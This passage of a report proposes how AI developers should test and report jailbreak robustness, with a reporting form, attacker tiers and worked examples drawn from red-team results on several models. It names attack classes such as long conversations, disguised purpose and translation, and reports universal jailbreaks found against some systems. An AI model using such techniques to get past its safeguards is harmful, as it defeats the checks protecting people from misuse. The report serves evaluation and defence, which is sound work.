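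If nobody had won, OpenAI could have concluded that this group didn't find one prompt that met those conditions in that app. It would have learned little about attacks spread over a long conversation, or about the same model in ChatGPT. The size of the prize also limits how much effort people put in. Someone who thinks they have a 2% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $500 on average, which pays for five hours at $100 an hour.

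Message limits and account bans affect what a test shows when it finds no jailbreak. If the developer bans participants as it would ban real attackers, the result is evidence about the whole product, including its monitoring. It is poor evidence about the classifiers, because participants may have run out of accounts before trying all their ideas. If the developer exempts participants from bans, the result is evidence about the classifiers but poor evidence about the whole product. A report should therefore state the message limit, how many accounts the developer banned, and whether the banned participants could continue.

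The developer may also be the one who stays silent after a bounty or a bug report. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a security researcher who told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. The researcher says that the company marked them "resolved", that one still worked with the same prompts shortly before Anthropic went public, and that emails about it went unanswered. If that account is right, a list of open reports would have left out a working jailbreak. A report marked "resolved" is evidence of a fix only if somebody has repeated the attack and seen it fail.

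### What a stopping rule adds

A stopping rule, set before testing begins, specifies when the test will end. Without one, a developer can stop before finding a jailbreak, or keep testing until it gets a run with no jailbreaks.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks, finds a jailbreak, makes a small fix and starts again with 1,000 new attacks. If the fixes don't help and the attack success rate stays at 0.3%, each run has about a 5% chance of finding no jailbreak. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64%, and a developer who published only that run could claim a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. Fixing and retesting is good practice, but the developer has to publish every run and what changed between them.

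A test can also end early. 0DIN was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access in June, so it treats the 11 jailbreaks it found as a minimum. If it had found none by then, readers would have needed to know how much of the planned test was left.

When a bounty pays in full only for the first universal jailbreak, participants have less reason to keep looking once somebody finds one. The result can show how long the first find took, but it gives little idea of how many other universal jailbreaks exist.

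Fixed budgets are easy to check, but they can end a test while the testers are still making progress. A better rule for human testers might be to stop after 20 person-days or five person-days after the last new partial success, whichever comes later. Testers who kept getting closer to a jailbreak would then have to continue, and finding no jailbreak would mean that their progress had stalled. These numbers are only examples, and the developer and testers should agree on the actual limits before they start and record any departure from them.

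### Whether a strong claim needs a structured argument

Some researchers think no test result alone can support a strong claim. Timm and colleagues set only a minimum standard. They write that a full safety case also needs careful risk modeling, innovative safeguards and a comprehensive approach to security. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test that finds no jailbreak would support one step of that argument.

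OpenAI argues similarly for GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next. The barriers are the usual training, classifiers and monitoring across conversations. OpenAI also reserves the model's most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders.

The argument depends heavily on whether the barriers fail independently. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if the same attacks beat all three, one in ten gets through. A developer therefore needs to test the barriers both separately and together.

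FAR.AI's data show why a result for the whole system isn't enough. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests at that stage, yet none of the 36 drew a harmful answer in ten tries. Neither product gave a harmful answer, but in chemistry they relied on different layers, so a looser input filter could matter much more for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

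One objection to safety cases is that they are hard to refute. When AISI finds a universal jailbreak, a developer can reply that the remaining barriers would still have prevented severe harm. That may be true, but the developer could say the same about any jailbreak. To make the argument testable, the developer should state in advance what would refute each step. For example, it could agree to withdraw its claim about account monitoring if a tester extracted answers to 50 forbidden questions before being banned.

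FAR.AI's test data are enough to support the claim that it found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations in mid-July. But a developer that claims terrorists can't get useful help with a weapon is making a prediction about people who will choose their own methods and may have months to work on them. More failed attacks from the same toolkit would lower the 3/n bound but add little support for that prediction. The developer would also need evidence from skilled adaptive attackers, its monitoring and its record of fixing jailbreaks.

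## A proposed reporting form for jailbreak defenses

Several official documents and system cards already cover parts of a good jailbreak report, but none of those described below covers all of it. The form proposed here is an attempt to fill the gaps, and it has no official standing.

### What existing guidance covers

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), has the most detailed list of what to report about the attackers. For every red-team exercise, developers should record which risk they were testing, what goal they gave the team, who was on it and with what expertise, and how much time, access and other resources it had. They should also summarize how far the team got and how the team interprets the outcome. The draft also recommends comparing the team with the attackers the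 developer is worried about. If the team falls short of them, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or an easier task.

That covers most of what a reader needs to know about the attackers. But the draft's list of what to document about red-teaming leaves out the judge's error rates, separate results for each class of attack, and false refusals.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts earlier in the process. Developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, against which attackers and on what assumptions. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is enough. The safeguards listed should include measures that keep attackers from getting access, as well as those that stop users from getting harmful answers. UK AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence, and sees value in publishing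 the final justification, with redactions if necessary. Stating the requirement first is a good idea because readers can check whether the developer changed it after seeing the results. But the accompanying template is a list of questions, so two developers could answer it fully and still publish figures that readers can't compare.

Other official guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves safeguard testing, including automated tests that only check for refusals, out of its best practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions, conflate different notions of performance and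 misstate the uncertainty. Jailbreak percentages have all three problems. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives its users. The guidance could eventually make severity ratings more consistent.

OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with a California law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cautions that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define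 catastrophic risk differently. Because one company can have two policies with different definitions of risk, a jailbreak report has to name the policy used in its tests.

Recent system cards report some of the remaining items. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Its safety overview of the model reports progress on unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals together. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, so a jailbreak result that named only the underlying model would be ambiguous.

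### A one-sentence version

An abstract or a press release has room for perhaps one sentence about robustness. It could follow this pattern, with the details in place of the italics:

> *Attackers* with *knowledge and feedback* spent *hours* attacking *system version* in *month*. Their most effective class of attack succeeded on *x of n* requests within *N* tries. The easiest serious break took *hours* to find and *minutes* to reuse. The system refused *y%* of harmless requests in the same field.

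If no attack succeeded, the middle of the sentence becomes "none of their *n* independent attacks succeeded, so attacks of that kind probably succeed less than *3 ÷ n* of the time". Here, "probably" means with 95% confidence.

A company that still wants to advertise a percentage could use the share of requests that withstood the most effective class of attack.

### The full form

| Field | What to report | Why it is there |
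|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Model version and settings, each safeguard that was on or off, and the test dates | The same model can have different safeguards, and developers change them often |
| 2. Attackers | Each person's hours, including failures; skill with models and with the harmful subject; knowledge of the defense; accounts and access; tools and computing costs | A failed attack means little if nobody tried hard |
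| 3. Adaptation | Whether attackers could change their methods, and what they saw after each try | A developer may have trained the defense on the attacks in a fixed set |
| 4. Success criterion and judge | The policy, how useful an answer must be, any threshold for "universal", and the judge's miss and false alarm rates on this system | A different judge can turn the same responses into a very different rate |
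| 5. Results by class | Successes and totals for each class of attack, worst class first, at several limits on the number of tries | Attackers will choose what works and keep trying |
| 6. Easiest serious break | Hours and dollars to find it, and the time and skill a second person needs to repeat it | Copying is often far easier than discovery |
| 7. Breadth and severity | The number of distinct techniques at each severity level, the range of requests each works on, and the tools used for comparison | Twenty harmless breaks can matter less than one serious one |
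| 8. False refusals | The share of harmless requests refused, for ordinary users and for people who work in the field, at the settings used for the attacks | A system can resist every attack by refusing everything |
| 9. If nothing broke | The number of independent attempts, the upper bound, the stopping rule and all earlier runs | "No jailbreaks found" could follow ten attempts or ten thousand |
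| 10. Testers and funding | Who attacked, judged and graded; who paid; what the pay depended on; who could block publication | Testers may gain from finding a break or from missing one |
| 11. Retest | The events that would make the result out of date, and the latest date for the next test | Safeguards and attackers both change |

The hours in the second and sixth fields help compare products, and a developer could also use them to estimate harm, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes. The developer first estimates how much harm people would cause without the AI system, based on how long causing it takes and how many novices would spend that much time. The developer then repeats the estimate for people using the system without safeguards, and again after adding the time needed to get past the safeguards. Subtracting the first estimate from the last gives the harm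 that the guarded system adds, for example in expected deaths per year.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt some crime if it took ten hours, but only 20 would if it took 100. A safeguard that adds 90 hours for each of them prevents 98% of the attempts. A block rate of 95% can't be used in this calculation because it isn't a length of time. The calculation fails if the first person to break the safeguard publishes the method, so the form has a separate entry for reuse.

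The success criterion and the false refusal rate both depend on where the developer meant to draw the line. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic has published four categories of request that testers could use for this:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, which security testers also do | Block |
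| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging code | Allow |

An answer to a request in the first two categories is a successful jailbreak, and a refusal in the last one is a false refusal. The third category needs its own line because Anthropic blocks many of those requests on purpose. Those blocks aren't classifier errors, but they still leave a security engineer without help. If a company counted only refusals of benign requests, its product would look more useful than it is to that engineer.

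The sixth field should also state the minimum access the attack needed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers determine this, considering access that ranges from limited API use to possession of the model's code and parameters.

### Four tiers of attacker

Readers who don't want to compare a dozen facts about the attackers need a shorthand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies state the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and mentions attackers from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups (well-resourced teams of hackers). It finds that companies' frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers. Their labels can also be vague. Amazon's framework refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as somebody with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. That description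 covers the attacker's skill but not their time or money.

The tiers below use raw facts instead. The limits are judgment calls, and testers should try them on real jailbreaks before relying on them.

| Tier | Working time | Skill | Knowledge and accounts | Tools | Points at the upper limit (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Up to 8 hours | None | Public information, one account | Published jailbreaks and an ordinary computer | 1 |
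| Persistent amateur | Up to 40 hours | Some skill with models or the subject | Public information, up to 10 accounts | Public models, up to $500 of computing | 8 |
| Expert | Up to 160 hours | Expert in attacking models, with a subject expert if necessary | Public information, under 100 accounts | Custom software, up to $20,000 of computing | 20 |
| Funded team | Anything longer | Several experts | Inside information or 100 or more accounts | Specially trained attacker models | No limit |

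A jailbreak belongs to the lowest tier whose limits it meets in every column. One that takes ten hours but needs an expert therefore counts as an expert's jailbreak, even though ten hours is within the amateur limit. Reporting the points is optional because anyone with the raw facts can calculate them from the jailbreak version of the Common Criteria table.

Each break gets two tiers, one for finding it and one for repeating it.

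### Birch's 95%, filled in

Birch is the invented company whose forty briefed specialists submitted 400 attacks, of which twenty succeeded. It advertised this as "95% blocked". Suppose each attack was aimed at one request for help with a cyberattack, with up to 100 tries. With some further invented details, Birch's form could look like this:

| Field | Birch's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Version 2.1, with input and output classifiers on and account bans off; March 2 to April 10, 2026 |
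| 2. Attackers | Forty specialists, about 9,000 hours in total; experts in attacking models, six of them also in hacking; a briefing on the classifiers; $12,000 of computing |
| 3. Adaptation | Full freedom to change methods, with the classifiers' verdict after every try |
| 4. Success criterion and judge | A working answer to a request that Birch's policy prohibits. People confirmed all 20 successes that the judge model flagged, and found 2 that it had missed in a random sample of 100 failures |
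| 5. Results by class | Long conversations: 15 of 60 (3 within ten tries, 9 within 50, 15 within 100). Disguised purpose: 3 of 140. Translation: 2 of 120. Uploaded files: 0 of 80 |
| 6. Easiest serious break | 11 hours to find with the briefing, 30 hours for an expert without it (expert tier); five minutes for a novice to repeat (copier tier) |
| 7. Breadth and severity | Six distinct techniques: one high, two medium and three low on Anthropic's draft scale. The high one accounts for all 15 breaks in long conversations |
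| 8. False refusals | 20 of 5,000 ordinary requests (0.4%); 45 of 500 harmless requests from security engineers (9%) |
| 9. If nothing broke | Uploaded files only: a success rate of up to about 4% is consistent with 80 failures. Testing stopped after six weeks, as planned; no earlier runs |
| 10. Testers and funding | Birch paid the specialists by the day, with a bonus for each break. Birch's own staff rated the severity |
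| 11. Retest | After any change to the classifiers, and by July 10, 2026 at the latest |

If 2% of the 380 recorded failures were actually breaks that the judge missed, there would be about eight more breaks, and the defense would have blocked about 93% of attacks instead of 95%. More importantly, an attacker who knew to use a long conversation would succeed a quarter of the time. That weakness looks fixable, because one technique accounts for all fifteen breaks in long conversations.

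Parts of the form make Birch look better than a bare 95% would. A rival that spent an afternoon running old prompts through its classifiers would have a much weaker entry in the second field. A customer, especially a security company, might also care more about the 9% false refusal rate than about the jailbreaks.

Birch's press release could then read: "Forty specialists who knew how our classifiers work spent about 9,000 hours attacking version 2.1 in spring 2026. Their most effective class of attack succeeded on 15 of 60 requests within 100 tries. The easiest serious break took 11 hours to find and five minutes to reuse. The system refused 9% of harmless security requests." Few marketing departments would publish that voluntarily, so customers or regulators will probably have to ask for it.

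### FAR.AI's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled in

FAR.AI's test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a good real example because the model broke in four domains and held in biology, so every field applies. The entries below come from Timm and colleagues:

| Field | Published result |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API, at the high reasoning setting, in the week of June 29, 2026. Full list of safeguards: not reported |
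| 2. Attackers | Software that combined 67 mostly public techniques at random, plus one experienced red-teamer. Hours: not reported |
| 3. Adaptation | None; the attacks were fixed, including any follow-up messages |
| 4. Success criterion and judge | Usable answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. On Gemini's responses, the judge missed 24.7% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of failures |
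| 5. Results by class | 18 of 1,000 random combinations and 231 of the expert's 500 were universal in at least one domain. Success rate for each class of attack: not reported |
| 6. Easiest serious break | About $307 in API fees for the first one in chemistry, the cheapest domain, for someone who already has the toolkit. Hours and reuse cost: not reported |
| 7. Breadth and severity | Universal jailbreaks in chemistry, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Severity ratings: not reported |
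| 8. False refusals | Not reported |
| 9. If nothing broke | Biology: none in 1,500 combinations. For the 1,000 random ones, a universal share of up to 0.3% is consistent with the result, before allowing for the judge's misses. The sample size was fixed |
| 10. Testers and funding | FAR.AI ran and judged the tests; experts from two outside companies reviewed half of the requests. Funder of the test: not reported |
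| 11. Retest | With each major new model. Latest date for the next test: not reported |

FAR.AI wasn't trying to fill in this form, and its report is more detailed than most. Some of the blanks would be easy to fill. The red-teamer could presumably say how long it took to choose 500 combinations, and a colleague could time how long it takes to reuse one. Without the hours, nobody can assign the break to a tier, because its $307 price is within a persistent amateur's limit but the time spent building the toolkit might not be.

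The blank for false refusals is the most important one on the form. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests to Gemini without a jailbreak, the service blocked 97% of the technical ones and all of the openly harmful ones before the model could write anything. In the other four domains, it blocked almost nothing at that stage. The biology filter may explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology, but it might also block many ordinary biology questions. Testing it with a few hundred harmless ones would show whether it does.

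Severity is harder to fill in. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They argue that checking these things wouldn't change the ranking of the models, which is probably right given how large the differences were. But a government would still need that information to decide how worried to be about one of the jailbreaks.

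### What small research groups can leave out

Most of the form takes little effort to fill in because testers already know the version, the dates, the hours, the attempt limit and who paid. A university group with one student and a small computing budget can report these facts even though it can't hire forty specialists.

Checking the judge takes more work. FAR.AI's five labelers judged 600 responses and gave a second opinion on a fifth of them, for a total of 720 judgments. At three minutes each, that would take 36 hours. At that pace, a student could check 100 responses in about five hours, enough for a rough estimate of the judge's error rate.

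Groups that need to cut the form should drop fields in this order:

1. The points and the tier, which readers can work out for themselves.
2. The severity levels. One general sentence about the most harmful answer can replace them.
3. The dollar costs, if the report gives the number of tries and the computing used.
4. The results at several attempt limits. A single limit is enough if the report states it.

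The form should keep the version, the attackers, the success criterion, the counts by class and the false refusals, because the success rate is close to meaningless without them. A group that skips a field should keep the row and write "not measured", so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a clean result.

Researchers who propose a new defense for an open model can also mark some fields as not applicable. They have no accounts to ban, for instance, and often no users whose ordinary requests they could sample.

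### What to share privately

Publishing the worst class of attack gives attackers a hint, and the more specific the class, the more it helps them. Birch's label gives away little, because a skilled attacker would try long conversations on the first day anyway. Naming the exact technique behind the fifteen breaks would reveal nearly everything about how to repeat them.

FAR.AI has a reasonable disclosure arrangement. It published the overall results, withheld the working details, and gave the companies an unredacted version before release. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request that version. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly recommends publishing as much about the safeguards as possible without making them ineffective.

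Following those examples, testers could privately share the exact prompts and techniques, the classifiers' thresholds, the most sensitive test requests, and the name of the worst class while the weakness remains open. In the public version, Birch could write "class A: 15 of 60, not yet fixed" and add the name after a repair or a stated deadline, whichever comes first. Without the deadline, a company could keep the name secret forever by never fixing the problem.

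Counts, hours, false refusal rates, funding and the existence of unfixed breaks should always be public. An attacker gains very little from learning that a jailbreak took 11 hours to find. Knowing this might encourage some people to try, but a claim of "95% blocked" that attracts customers to a weak product seems worse.

### Choosing a convenient tier

A company could test its product only against copiers, find no jailbreaks, and announce that the product withstood every attack. To prevent this, the form should list all four tiers and mark any that were skipped as "not tested". The headline should also give the lowest tier in which a serious jailbreak succeeded, for the same reason that Common Criteria evaluators base their rating on the easiest successful attack.

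Weak testers are a harder problem. In the table, forty inexperienced contractors with six months and a generous budget would look like a funded team, but they might find nothing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to choose teams for their ability to succeed, with incentives that don't conflict with the goal, but an outsider can't easily check a team's ability or incentives.

A better check is to have the same team attack a system with known weaknesses first. FAR.AI's random combinations failed against Claude Fable 5 but produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so readers know the toolkit works. Human teams could do the same with an older version of the product. If they can't break a version that others have broken, their failure against the new one is weak evidence that it is secure. This check adds perhaps a few days to a test, and its result belongs in the second field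 of the form.

### False precision

The form's eleven fields can make results look more exact than they are. Birch's 15 successes in 60 attacks give a rate of 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 37%. Even that range assumes the attacks were independent, which they weren't, since one technique produced all 15 successes. Reporting "15 of 60" is more honest than reporting "25.0%" because it shows readers how small the sample is.

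The 11 hours for the easiest break are even less certain, because another equally skilled person might have needed 3 hours or 60.

Some people will still quote one number from the form in a headline. If they choose the worst-class rate, they will at least err on the side of caution. They shouldn't rank two products based on worst-class rates of 22% and 25%, but a difference as large as 2% versus 25% is enough to act on if the attackers were similar and the attempt limit was the same.
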